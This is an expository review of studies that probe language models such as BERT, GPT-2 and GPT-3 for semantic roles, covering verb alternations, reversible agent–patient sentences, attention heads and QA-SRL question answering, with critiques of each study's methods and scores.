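The subject of *melt* causes the melting in "The sun melted the butter", but it is what melts in "The butter melted". With *fear* and *frighten*, the verb and the grammatical position were enough to determine the subject's role. With *melt*, a probe also needs information about whether the verb has an object.

*Melt* takes part in an alternation, meaning it can express the same participants in different sentence patterns. Beth Levin, whose verb classes VerbNet follows, catalogued dozens of alternations in her 1993 book *English Verb Classes and Alternations*. Verbs with similar meanings can allow different patterns. Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, give the example of *break* and *cut*. Both "Janet broke the cup" and "The cup broke" are grammatical, but "Margaret cut the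 bread" is grammatical while "The bread cut" is not.

Other verbs can drop their object without any change in the subject's role. Merlo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbird Language Matrices*, compare the two kinds:

| Sentence | Object? | Subject's role |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher opened the door | yes | agent |
| The door opened | no | patient |
| The artist paints this door | yes | agent |
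| The artist paints | no | agent |

A linear probe can label all four subjects correctly if the hidden states it reads mark the kind of verb and the presence of an object. The score for "patient" can start at −1.5 and gain 1 if the verb is like *open* and 1 if there is no object. Only the subject of "The door opened" then scores above 0. A weighted sum could not label the roles of *fear* and *frighten* because the two verbs put the same roles in opposite positions, which doesn't happen here. If a linear probe fails on verbs like *open*, its restriction to weighted sums is not enough to explain the failure.

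Some alternations involve a location. The object is the substance that moves in "Jack sprayed paint on the wall", but it is the place where the substance ends up in "Jack sprayed the wall with paint". *Pour* allows only the first pattern, so "Tamara poured water into the bowl" is fine, but "Tamara poured the bowl with water" is not.

### Degrees of agency

Dowty, whose idea lies behind proto-role properties, argued in 1991 that agent and patient are prototypes, which a participant can resemble more or less closely. A typical agent is sentient, acts deliberately, causes the event and moves. A typical patient changes state, often bit by bit, because of what another participant does. A cook who melts butter has most of the agent properties. The sun can also melt butter, but it isn't a typical agent, because it can't intend to melt anything and has few agent properties besides causing the event.

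Dowty's properties may also help explain how verbs without an object behave. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (Neu, Dillon and Erk, 2025) compares *freeze* with *play*. English allows "the frozen lake" but not "the played child". Many linguists think this is because the lake undergoes a change while the child does something deliberately.

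Neu and colleagues tested the idea on 138 verbs with GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors. They drew an agency line through the vector space from *affected* at one end to *think*, *you*, *he*, *she* and *causally* at the other, and measured where each verb fell along it. A second line represented whether an event has a natural endpoint. The verbs' positions on the two lines together predicted how acceptable people found phrases like "the frozen lake" much better than people's ratings of the verbs did. But they had chosen the words that defined the lines to fit the same acceptability judgements, which gave the lines an advantage. Words such as *deliberate* and *volition* didn't improve the fit, so the agency line may partly reflect which verbs occur near words for people.

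### What a verb allows and what a phrase does

The ability to appear with or without an object is a property of the verb *melt*, while the butter's role as patient depends on the context of a particular sentence. A model could learn that both sentences with *melt* are grammatical without representing what melts in either. The study of GloVe vectors measures only knowledge about verbs, because each word has the same vector in every sentence.

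Most of the probe evidence on alternations also concerns verbs. In *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings*, Kann, Warstadt and colleagues (2018) built two data sets from Levin's book. LaVA lists which patterns each of 515 verbs allows across five alternations. FAVA contains nearly 10,000 sentences that use these verbs, each labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kann and colleagues trained probes with a hidden layer on context-free verb vectors and on sentence vectors from a small network. The results were mostly weak to moderate.

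Yi and colleagues repeated the tests with a linear probe on the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ELECTRA. They made one vector for each verb by averaging its hidden states over the grammatical FAVA sentences that contain it. They trained the probe to predict from this vector whether the verb allows a given pattern, and tested it on verbs that did not appear in training.

The scores are Matthews correlations, which compare the probe's answers with the correct ones:

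MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect probe scores 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Accuracy would be misleading because a probe that always answered "no" would be 98% accurate on the rarest pattern, which only 11 of 514 verbs allow.

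| Pattern | Example | Context-free vectors | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No object | The vase dropped | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Recipient after *to* | Liz gave a gift to the boy | 0.320 | 0.954 |
| Two objects | Liz gave the boy a gift | 0.482 | 0.976 |
| Location as object | Sue loaded the truck with wood | 0.645 | 0.972 |
| Location after a preposition | Sue loaded wood onto the truck | 0.253 | 0.969 |

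The other three models scored almost as high or slightly higher. For two other patterns, the data included only verbs that allow them, so the probe's 100% accuracy is meaningless.

These scores may overstate what the models know about verbs, because a probe could succeed by detecting which sentence patterns went into each averaged vector. The grammatical sentences for *break* include some without an object, while those for *cut* all have one. Yi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and report that including ungrammatical sentences made a negligible difference in early tests. Including them removes the simplest clue, but a hidden state might still encode that "The bread cut" is odd. Vectors from before the first layer, which contain no context, did only modestly better than the ones Kann and colleagues used, so most of the improvement came from hidden states that already contained information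 from the test sentences.

Yi and colleagues also ran a control task with random labels for one of the location patterns. The linear probe was 98.5% accurate on the real labels and about 56.5% accurate on the random ones. This gap is weaker support than it seems, because the test verbs were new to the probe. Nothing it had memorised could help it predict their random labels, so even a very powerful probe would have done badly on them.

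### Judging whole sentences

In the other experiment, the probe received the average of all the hidden states in a sentence and had to decide whether the sentence was grammatical. These are the correlations for each model's best layer:

| Alternation | Small network, 2018 | BERT | DeBERTa | ELECTRA | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janet broke the cup / The cup broke | 0.603 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.864 | 0.725 |
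| gave a gift to the boy / gave the boy a gift | 0.413 | 0.678 | 0.633 | 0.670 | 0.802 |
| loaded wood onto the truck / loaded the truck with wood | 0.323 | 0.625 | 0.704 | 0.830 | 0.470 |
| Fear remained / There remained fear | 0.528 | 0.716 | 0.744 | 0.828 | 0.725 |
| Ada clapped her hands / Ada clapped | 0.753 | 0.842 | 0.826 | 0.869 | 0.793 |

Verbs of giving and loading were the hardest in both studies. In the earlier study, the probe was 76.0% accurate on verbs of giving, below the 82.1% it could have reached by calling every sentence grammatical. Kann and colleagues point out that these verbs take up to three participants, while the easier alternations include simpler patterns. They suggest that verbs like *clap* were easiest because they often occur near the word for the body part involved. RoBERTa and DeBERTa did best on those verbs at the first layer, which fits this explanation.

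ELECTRA scored highest on every alternation except the one with verbs of giving. Its training task was to spot words that another network had replaced, which is close to spotting ungrammatical sentences. All the scores are probably a little too high, since Yi and colleagues chose the best layer using the test sentences.

This experiment measures whether a verb fits the pattern around it, but it doesn't measure roles. The correct answer is "grammatical" for both "Janet broke the cup" and "The cup broke", although the subject is the agent in the first sentence and the patient in the second.

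### When the noun decides the role

Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, asked models about roles directly. They used verbs whose subject can be either agent or patient even without an object. In "This author writes easily", the author does the writing, but in "This passage writes easily", the passage is what gets written. The sentences have the same structure, so only the noun indicates the subject's role.

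The researchers combined 23 such verbs with 233 nouns and suitable adverbs to make 820 combinations. They gave 14 models from the BLOOM, GPT-2 and GPT-3 families a prompt with four solved examples, then compared the probabilities of the answers "agent" and "patient". There were three experiments:

| Item | Example | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noun alone | author | the noun's typical role |
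| Sentence without an object | This passage writes easily | the noun |
| Sentence with an object | Something writes this author easily | grammatical position |

For the nouns alone, 19 people rated how likely each noun was to be an agent. The next table shows how closely other measures matched their average ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Another group of the same annotators | 0.968 |
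| GPT-3 text-davinci-003 | 0.939 |
| How often the noun is a subject rather than an object in Google's parsed book corpus | 0.762 |
| GPT-2 small, the next-best model | 0.650 |
| How often the noun is Arg0 rather than Arg1 in PropBank | 0.555 |

One model thus matched people's judgements better than either corpus did. PropBank's low figure is partly due to its small size. Only 166 of the nouns appeared in the relevant roles, many of them just a few times. PropBank did better than the book corpus on nouns with at least 27 occurrences, but only 33 nouns occurred that often.

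On sentences without an object, text-davinci-003 answered correctly about 91% of the time. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 58%, and more than half of the models scored lower. In 147 of its 148 mistakes across two orderings of the examples, text-davinci-003 labeled a patient as an agent. Nearly half of its mistakes involved vehicles, as in "This jet flies smoothly", where people could also take the jet to be the agent.

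text-davinci-003 was right on 99% of sentences with an object, including odd ones such as "Something writes this author easily", in which a typical agent is in the patient's position. Its answers could therefore follow the grammar even when it conflicted with a noun's typical role.

The noun was enough to answer every question in one experiment, and the position was enough in the other, so the results don't show that the model combined the two. Each experiment also had its own solved examples, which could have shown the model which clue to use. A harder test would mix both kinds of sentence under a single prompt.

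### Typical role as a shortcut

A probe can use a noun's typical role in the same way, since people usually act and butter usually melts.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Subjecthood*, found this kind of influence even in a purely grammatical task. They trained probes with a hidden layer on multilingual BERT to tell the subjects of verbs from their objects, using only sentences that had both. In most of the 24 languages, accuracy passed 90% in layers 7 to 10. But the probes were more likely to classify animate nouns as subjects. After allowing for the noun's actual position, animacy raised the probability of "subject" by 16%. The probes also gave uncertain results for the subjects of passive sentences, such as the lawyer in "The lawyer was chased by a cat".

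Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that multilingual BERT represents being a subject as a matter of degree that depends partly on meaning. The model may instead mark subjects cleanly and also mark animacy, and the probes may have learned to use both because subjects in ordinary text tend to be animate. Training the probes on data in which half of the subjects and half of the objects are animate would help distinguish these explanations.

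### Results from 2025 and 2026

Merlo and colleagues found that the role of the subject still causes errors, although the models they tested, ELECTRA and the first GPT, are old. They trained a small network to choose the eighth sentence in a pattern from a list, given averaged hidden states for the first seven. With verbs like *break*, its main mistake was to choose a sentence like "The student broke" when the pattern required "The vase broke".

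They interpret this as a tendency to treat the first participant as an agent, which people also have, but their results fit a general confusion between agent and patient better. With verbs like *paint*, the main mistake was also choosing a subject with the wrong role, and there it meant choosing a patient where an agent was correct.

Larger models do much better when researchers test their answers. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested nine sentence patterns, including "N1 bought N2 a gift" and "N1 pushed N2 awake" (N1 and N2 are names or nouns). The models had to decide, for example, who gave the gift or who became awake. Small models trained on about as many words as a child encounters scored near chance, and open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some patterns. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, interpreted most patterns correctly.

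GPT-5's scores are not quite comparable with the other models' scores because Oba and Sugawara prompted GPT-5 for its answers but compared sentence probabilities for the others. A version of GPT-5 had also written the test sentences. Scores fell substantially when Oba and Sugawara replaced words with invented ones, which suggests that the models relied on familiar words as well as the sentence pattern.

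So a newer model also does well, as text-davinci-003 did, at least when answering questions. These studies don't show whether a linear probe could read the same roles from a current model's hidden states.

### Sentences that separate the clues

A better test would include subjects whose role is unusual for the kind of thing they are:

| Subject | Agent or cause | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The cook melted the butter | The climber froze |
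| Thing | The sun melted the butter | The butter melted |

A probe that labels every person an agent and every thing a patient gets the cook and the butter right, but the climber and the sun wrong. It would score 50% if the four cases were equally common, but 90% if nine subjects in ten had their typical role. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for each case. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses reversible sentences, in which the same participants exchange roles, so a probe can't tell the roles apart by checking which participant is a person and which is a thing.

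Alternations allow a closer comparison. "The ice" is the agent in "The ice cracked the pipe" and the patient in "The ice cracked", though the subject, verb and position are the same and only the object differs. A probe on context-free vectors of the subject and verb must give the same answer for both, so it can't beat 50% on such pairs. The test should also include pairs like "The artist painted the door" and "The artist painted", or a probe could just learn that a subject without an object is a patient.

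In models that read from left to right, the hidden states for *ice* and *cracked* are identical in the two sentences, because *the pipe* comes later. With those models, the probe also has to read a later token, such as the full stop.

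## Sentence pairs in which agent and patient trade places

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words, and either person could plausibly save the other, so the words alone don't show who the agent is. Using pairs like this, some researchers trained a probe to label a noun inside each sentence, and others compared the vectors of whole sentences. Labelling nouns worked much better, but the results don't conflict because the two methods test very different things.

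### Nouns in unusual positions

In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to tell whether a noun was the subject or the object of its verb. The probes had a hidden layer and took the noun's hidden state in BERT or GPT-2 as input. The training data was 1,728 nouns from ordinary text, half subjects and half objects.

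Most nouns in ordinary text are in the position their meaning suggests. To separate these from the rest, the researchers ran a probe on context-free word vectors and counted a noun as typical if the probe predicted its position correctly. For typical nouns, accuracy was high from the first layer onwards. For the others, the early layers mostly reflected the word's usual position, and the probe became accurate only after the middle layers.

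The researchers then swapped the subject and object in real sentences to produce ones like "The onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes classified the nouns correctly in both versions, although the words were the same. A noun's approximate position was not enough to explain this. When the researchers shuffled the words so that none moved more than two places, new probes scored close to chance on nouns in unusual positions.

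These results concern grammar. A verb with both a subject and an object is normally active, so its subject is usually also the agent, and the experiment can't separate subjects from agents. GPT-2 also provides an easy clue to which noun is the subject, because it processes text from left to right and has usually not reached the verb when it processes the subject.

### Similarity between whole sentences

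Denning and colleagues added passive sentences, which separate the agent from the subject. They tested BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion. Their first experiment used 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and four variants of each:

| Variant | Content words | Pattern | Roles | Similarity rank in all four models | People's ratings |
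|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | same | active | reversed | 1 | lower |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | passive | same | 2 | higher |
| The attorney rescued the writer | near-synonyms | active | same | 3 | higher |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | near-synonyms | passive | reversed | 4 | lower |

The researchers represented each sentence with one vector. For BERT, they used the final hidden state of the marker that the model adds at the start of its input, and for the other models they used the final hidden state of the full stop. They rescaled the entries so that a few large ones could not dominate, then measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Separately, 117 people rated how similar the sentences were.

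In all four models, reversing the roles changed the vector less than switching to the passive did. People's similarity ratings showed the opposite pattern. They rated the passive sentence with the same roles as no less similar to the original than the near-synonym version was. They rated the sentence with reversed roles as no more similar to the original than the variant in which everything had changed was.

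Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' vectors more than roles do. But the ranking depends primarily on shared words, since both variants that keep the original nouns and verb rank above both variants that use near-synonyms. Words may also contribute to the difference between the top two, because "The author saved the lawyer" has the same words as the original, while the passive adds *was* and *by* and moves the full stop two places later.

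### How similarity can hide a readable role

Low sensitivity to roles in a similarity score doesn't mean that a probe can't read them. Suppose each sentence vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one for the words, one for the syntax and one for the roles. Switching to the passive reverses the syntax part, and exchanging the participants reverses the role part. If the squared lengths of the parts are W, S and R, the cosine similarities to the original sentence are

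reversed roles: (W + S − R) / (W + S + R)

passive, same roles: (W − S + R) / (W + S + R)

With W = 90, S = 9 and R = 1, the two similarities are 0.98 and 0.82, so the sentence with the opposite meaning looks far more similar to the original. Yet a linear probe that reads only the role direction would identify the agent every time. The experiment therefore shows only that the role part is smaller than the syntax part plus any effect of the added words. In real vectors, the role part must also stand out from other variation in the same direction for a probe to read it, and only a probe can test whether it does.

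Zhang and McCoy (2026) found evidence that the full stop can hold such information. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, they used linear probes to recover subjects and objects from it in newer models, though only for one fixed sentence pattern.

The similarity result has held up in later work. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, compared language models with brain scans of 30 people reading 108 sentences. In the models, sentences with exchanged participants were about as similar as sentences with small changes of wording. A system with a separate vector for each semantic role gave the exchanged sentences lower similarity scores and matched the brain data better. On pairs that shared many words, its correlation with brain activity was 0.070, against −0.045 for the language models. Both figures are tiny, and people's own similarity ratings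 had almost no correlation with the same scans, so matching brain activity is an uncertain measure of whether a vector captures meaning.

### Twelve sentence structures

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for role information in any part of the vector. They also wanted to block a shortcut. With only simple actives and passives, two sentences have the same roles if their nouns come in opposite orders and just one of them contains *by*. So the researchers wrote 50 sets of sentences about events such as giving, using 12 structures, including these:

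- The man gave the woman the milk.
- It was the woman who the man gave the milk to.
- The milk was given to the woman by the man.

Swapping the man and the woman in each structure brought each set to 24 sentences. The study calls the woman in these examples the patient, though she would be the recipient in many role schemes.

Noun order is nearly useless for telling whether two sentences have the same roles, because six of the structures mention the giver first and six mention the recipient first. A rule that two sentences have the same roles whenever their nouns come in the same order would be right for 30 of the 66 possible pairs of structures, and the opposite rule would be right for 36.

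Cosine similarity again showed little effect of roles. Pairs with the same roles were more similar than pairs with reversed roles in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon when the sentences differed in one syntactic feature, such as active or passive, but not when they differed in two or three. When the sentences differed in none, reversed pairs were more similar in all four models. The choice of pairs may explain that last result. If the study compared every pair of sentences in a set, as described, 12 of the 22 reversed pairs in this group had the same structure, as in "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk". Two different sentences with the same roles could not match so closely.

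For the main test, the researchers subtracted one sentence's vector from the other's and used a linear classifier on the difference to predict whether the two sentences had the same roles. They trained the classifier on pairs from ten structures, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 66 choices of the two test structures. Joining the two vectors end to end instead gave similar or weaker results.

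In many layers, accuracy was above the 50% expected from guessing, but it was mostly below 60%. The fifth layer of GPT-2 did best, with a 95% confidence interval of 59.4% to 66.7%. Its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures in the test, and it was near or below chance in more than a third of the 66 tests.

Denning and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign of overfitting, but a score of 32% also suggests that the vectors differed systematically. Each test had 200 pairs, so a classifier without any relevant information would rarely score far from 100, and this one got 64 right. Apparently, the rule that worked for the training structures gave the wrong answer for these two.

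### Whether two sentences share an agent

The question put to the classifier has a difficulty that the study does not discuss. Deciding whether two sentences have the same agent is an equality test, and a weighted sum is bad at equality for the same reason that it fails on *fear* and *frighten*. Suppose the vector for each sentence contains +1 if the man is the giver and −1 if the woman is. A linear probe could then read the giver from any single sentence without error. But the classifier has to compare two sentences:

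| First sentence | Second sentence | Difference | Same giver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | no |

The "yes" pairs lie between the two kinds of "no" pair, so no single threshold separates the two answers. If the four rows are equally common, a linear rule can classify at most 75% of pairs correctly, and joining the codes end to end doesn't raise that limit.

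Richer vectors don't necessarily help either. Take two sentence structures, each with one version in which the man gives and one in which the woman gives. If the same structure always comes first in the pair, the four comparisons follow the same pattern as the four word pairs in "Gary feared and frightened Anna", so a linear classifier must get at least one wrong, whatever the vectors contain. If the order is random, it still can't average more than 75% accuracy.

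This limit may have affected the experiment, depending on how the researchers ordered the pairs. Ten structures form 45 pairs, each with four combinations of roles, in 50 sets. That makes 9,000 sentence pairs, exactly the number the study reports for training, so each pair must have appeared in only one order, which the paper doesn't specify.

One test on GPT-2 reached 99.5%, and a classifier using BERT's attention averaged 79%. A linear classifier could not have reached these scores if the order of the sentences had been random or had depended only on their structures. It could have reached them if the sentences in which the man gives always came before those in which the woman gives, because the last row of the table would then never occur and a threshold between 0 and 2 would separate the rest. The other possibility is that the classifier was not strictly linear.

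So the limit on equality tests doesn't by itself explain the low accuracy on hidden states. With a favourable order, a linear classifier could have scored 100% if the models had stored roles in a suitable form. The result is some evidence that they didn't, at least in these tokens. But a score that may depend on the order of a list is a poor measure of what a model represents. Using every pair in both orders would remove the clue from the order, and a linear classifier could then average at most 75%, even if the model stored every role perfectly.

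A stronger probe could compare the two sentences itself. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer to judge whether two vectors were equal, and tested it on vectors it had never seen. Because such a network can learn equality, its success as a probe on sentence pairs would not show that the language model had compared the sentences. The language model couldn't have compared them, because it processed each one separately. In the exclusive-or combinations discussed in *Compressed Computation*, by contrast, both features belong to the same input, so the model can combine them itself.

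### Asking about one sentence at a time

A more direct test is to train a linear probe to identify the agent in each sentence. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Bag of Concepts?* with sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse. The probe predicted from the sentence's last token whether a chosen noun was agent or patient. The sentences used four constructions, one of which covered actives and passives, and the chosen noun came first in some and second in others. On three models with 12 or 27 billion parameters, the probe was 97.5% to 98.9% accurate when trained and tested on the same pair of nouns.

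With a new pair of nouns, accuracy fell to 28.3%. Some failure was unavoidable in this design because the probe's only input was the sentence vector. For a sentence about a driver and a passenger, that input doesn't specify which noun the question concerns, so the probe could do no better than chance even if the vector made both roles perfectly clear. That would explain a score of 50%, but not one well below it. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the lower score to the way they set up the probe.

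The comparison suggests that scores in the earlier study may also have been low because vectors encode "the doctor is the agent" and "the driver is the agent" in different directions. Denning and colleagues used all 50 sets of nouns in both training and testing, so their classifier could have learned about each set, but it needed a single weighted sum that worked for all of them and for new structures. The later study doesn't contradict theirs, because it used newer models and an easier task, and its high scores come from familiar nouns and presumably familiar constructions.

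Denning and colleagues acknowledge that roles may be stored non-linearly or in tokens they didn't test. In the first experiment they also tried the average of all tokens and, for BERT, the verb, with much the same results. To find out whether word prediction alone leads a model to represent roles, they tested only base models, which have learned to predict words but have had no further training on human feedback. Their results therefore don't apply directly to chatbots.

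### Roles in attention weights

The same study found much clearer signs of roles in BERT's attention heads. A head controls how much information each token receives from each other token. The weight from token i to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ₘ / √d)

where **q**ᵢ and **k**ⱼ are vectors of length d that the head computes from the two tokens' hidden states. The sum runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on, so the weights from any one token add up to 1. The head then takes a third vector from each token, averages these vectors using the weights, and passes the result to token i.

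Suppose an attention head gives *man* a weight of 0.6 and *woman* a weight of 0.1 when it updates *given* in "The woman was given the milk by the man". If it also gives *man* more weight than *woman* when it updates *gave* in "The man gave the woman the milk", its weights track the giver despite the change in syntax.

For each attention head, Denning and colleagues collected ten weights per sentence. These were the weights in both directions between the two people, the verb and the thing given, except the two between the verb and the thing. The classifier received the weights for both sentences joined into one list. They tested only BERT because heads in the other models can't draw on later words.

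The best of BERT's 144 attention heads, in layer 11, averaged 79%. It was also far more consistent than the hidden states, scoring 80.1% on sentences that shared all the syntactic features and 78.4% on those that differed in three. The verb and the word for the thing given both gave more weight to the agent than to the patient. The patient also gave more weight to the agent than the agent gave to the patient. These patterns held in most structures. Such heads are unusual, however. In a 2024 version of the study, this head scored 83% on the structures that people had rated, while the other heads averaged 49.8%.

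Attention weights might reveal roles that a sentence vector doesn't, for several reasons. Each weight concerns a particular pair of words, while the vector for a full stop has to summarise the whole sentence. A weight also comes from multiplying two vectors, so it can depend on how a noun and a verb combine. And the hidden states don't store the weights. If *given* receives information from *man*, that information goes into the vector for *given* and may never reach the token the researchers used for the whole sentence.

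The attention classifier probably also had an easier task than the hidden-state classifier. To score 79%, it almost certainly needed weights matched to the nouns, so that one number always concerned *man* and another always concerned *woman*. Weights ordered by grammatical position would have been nearly identical for "The man gave the woman the milk" and "The woman gave the man the milk", so the classifier could not have told the sentences apart. With matched weights, it could apply the same rule to all 50 sets without working out which noun was which, while the hidden-state classifier had no such help.

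Denning and colleagues compare the 79% with a human figure of 70.3%. This is the share of participants who rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles, when the sentences differed in one or two syntactic features. In the 2024 version, which used different participants and sentences, the share was 56.9%. Participants rated similarity and were not asked to identify who gave what to whom. The figures therefore measure how much roles affected their ratings, and don't show that the attention head identifies roles more accurately than people do.

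A head can also track a relation without having much effect on what the model predicts. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. After openings such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to *bed* and compared the probabilities of *blooming*, which suits a flower, and *made*, which suits a bed. Their scale runs from 0, where the model behaves as it would after "The bed is", to 1, where it behaves as it would after "The flower is".

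The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so GPT-2 still mostly treated the flower as the subject. On this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than the effect of redirecting four randomly chosen heads, but a second measure, based on all possible next words, showed a larger effect for the subject heads. GPT-2 seems to have other ways of linking a verb to its subject, and BERT may also have other ways of linking a verb to its agent. Denning and colleagues did not test whether changing their best head's attention would change BERT's predictions.

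## Role questions put to small models trained from scratch

For *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four decoders from scratch, so they knew what text each model had seen. The models have 0.4 to 57 million parameters in their transformer layers and learned to predict words in WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. The researchers gave each model a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", whose answer is a span of the sentence. They wanted to know how much of the ability to answer comes from learning to predict words and how much from later training on the questions.

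### Questions in place of role labels

The questions come from QA-SRL, a method that He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2015) introduced in *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* for recording semantic roles. Annotators without linguistic training write questions about each verb and answer them with phrases from the sentence. For a sentence that begins "UCD finished the 2006 championship", they wrote "Who finished something?" (UCD) and "What did someone finish?" (the 2006 championship). The questions follow a template with seven slots. The annotation instructions are 5 pages long, compared with 89 for PropBank. The first data set covers 3,200 sentences and about 7,800 verbs.

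The answers matched about 90% of PropBank's core arguments and 64% of its modifiers. They also include participants and circumstances that have no grammatical link to the verb. One sentence says that it was a man's mother's birthday, so he was going to play her favourite tune. An annotator asked when he would play it and gave the birthday as the answer, although the grammar doesn't attach the birthday to *play*. *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (Roit, Klein and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier QA-SRL parser, whose output was checked by hand, recovered 82% of the explicit arguments but only half of the implicit ones, like the birthday.

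The question word often reveals much of the role. These shares are calculated from the counts that He and colleagues published for newspaper text:

| Question word | Most common PropBank role | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| When | time | 89% |
| Who | Arg0 | 80% |
| What | Arg1 | 70% |
| Where | place | 42% |
| How | manner | 35% |

A model can therefore answer many "when" questions by finding a date, and many "who" questions by finding a person, without representing how either relates to the verb. Most of the other useful clues come from grammar. He et al. trained a linear classifier on the question and an automatic parse of the sentence. It picked a word inside the correct answer 79% of the time in newspaper text and 82% in Wikipedia, compared with about 26% for choosing one of the verb's grammatical dependents at random.

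The task also reverses most role probes, which take an argument and predict its role. Here the question describes the role, and the model has to find the argument. A model can be better at one of these than the other. Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, had GPT-4o produce both questions and answers for sentences in Hebrew, Russian and French. It scored 63 to 68 F1 at finding the right phrases, but only 38 to 47 when its question also had to express the right role. The lower scores are partly due to a strict automatic comparison. When the researchers examined 50 rejected Hebrew questions, about half were acceptable.

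Annotators don't write every possible question. In *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing*, FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues (2018) measured coverage of 86.6% for the original 2015 QA-SRL data and 72.4% for their own larger corpus. Griffiths and Musolesi mistakenly give the original data's coverage as about 72.4% and suggest that this may lower their scores. But missing questions can't lower the score of a model that only has to answer the questions it receives.

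### Three scores for each model

The researchers compared three versions of each model. The first had random weights. In the second, the transformer layers kept the weights they had learned from Wikipedia, and the researchers trained a linear layer on top to select the answer. They call this version frozen. In the third, all the weights could change during training on the questions. The F1 scores for the smallest and largest models are:

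| Version | 0.4 million parameters | 57 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Frozen | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 44.6 | 65.8 |

Griffiths and Musolesi summarise these results in an emergence score, which is the share of the possible improvement that the frozen model achieves:

emergence = (frozen − untrained) / (fine-tuned − untrained)

For the largest model, this is

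(44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 18.6 / 39.7 = 0.47

By this measure, learning to predict words accounts for a little under half of the model's total gain. For the smallest model, the share is 12.2 / 20.4 = 0.60.

The emergence score falls as the models grow, even though the frozen model improves. The frozen model's lead over the untrained model rises from 12.2 to 18.6 points, but the fine-tuned model's lead nearly doubles, from 20.4 to 39.7 points, so the frozen model's share of it shrinks. If fine-tuning had raised the largest model to only 57.2, its emergence score would also have been 0.60, with the same frozen model. The decline therefore shows that larger models gain more from training on the questions, not that they learn less about roles from Wikipedia.

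### What "frozen" left free to change

In the frozen version, the researchers also trained the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Unlike an ordinary probe, which only reads a model's hidden states, this training changes the input to every layer, so it can make the model compute something new.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the vectors for input and output tokens in two-layer transformers, leaving the layers in between at their random initial values. In one task, the model saw a list of markers, each followed by a value, and then had to give the value for one of the markers. This resembles finding the phrase that answers a question. The models got 100% right, but accuracy fell to 17.7% when the researchers trained only the output vectors. Solving the task therefore depended on training the input vectors.

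The comparison with an untrained model gives Griffiths and Musolesi some protection, because their random networks stayed near 26 F1. But it can't separate what the trained layers already computed from what they could compute after their inputs changed. The researchers therefore ran a stricter version. They fixed every embedding except the one for the marker that separates the question from the sentence, and trained only that vector and the answer layer. The table gives averages over five runs:

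| Transformer parameters | Trained on Wikipedia | Untrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 23.9 | 24.4 | −0.5 |
| 3.2 million | 27.9 | 27.4 | 0.5 |
| 18.9 million | 30.5 | 27.8 | 2.7 |
| 57 million | 31.6 | 28.0 | 3.6 |

The gain is statistically significant for the two larger models but not for the two smaller ones. At the largest size, the gain is 3.6 points instead of 18.6. With the stricter scores, the emergence formula gives about 0.10 instead of 0.47.

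Training the embeddings does not by itself explain the other 15 points. Fixing the embeddings lowered the largest trained model's score by 13.1 points, but the untrained model's score rose from 26.1 to 28.0. If both models were equally free to adjust their embeddings in the first experiment, only the one trained on Wikipedia benefited. The 18.6 points are therefore good evidence that learning to predict words makes a model much easier to adapt to role questions, but weak evidence that the model had learned the roles before it was adapted.

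Even the 3.6-point gain over the untrained model may come partly from the word embeddings rather than the transformer layers. Embeddings learned from Wikipedia can indicate which words refer to people or dates, so they could account for some of the gain if the untrained model's embeddings were random as well as its layers.

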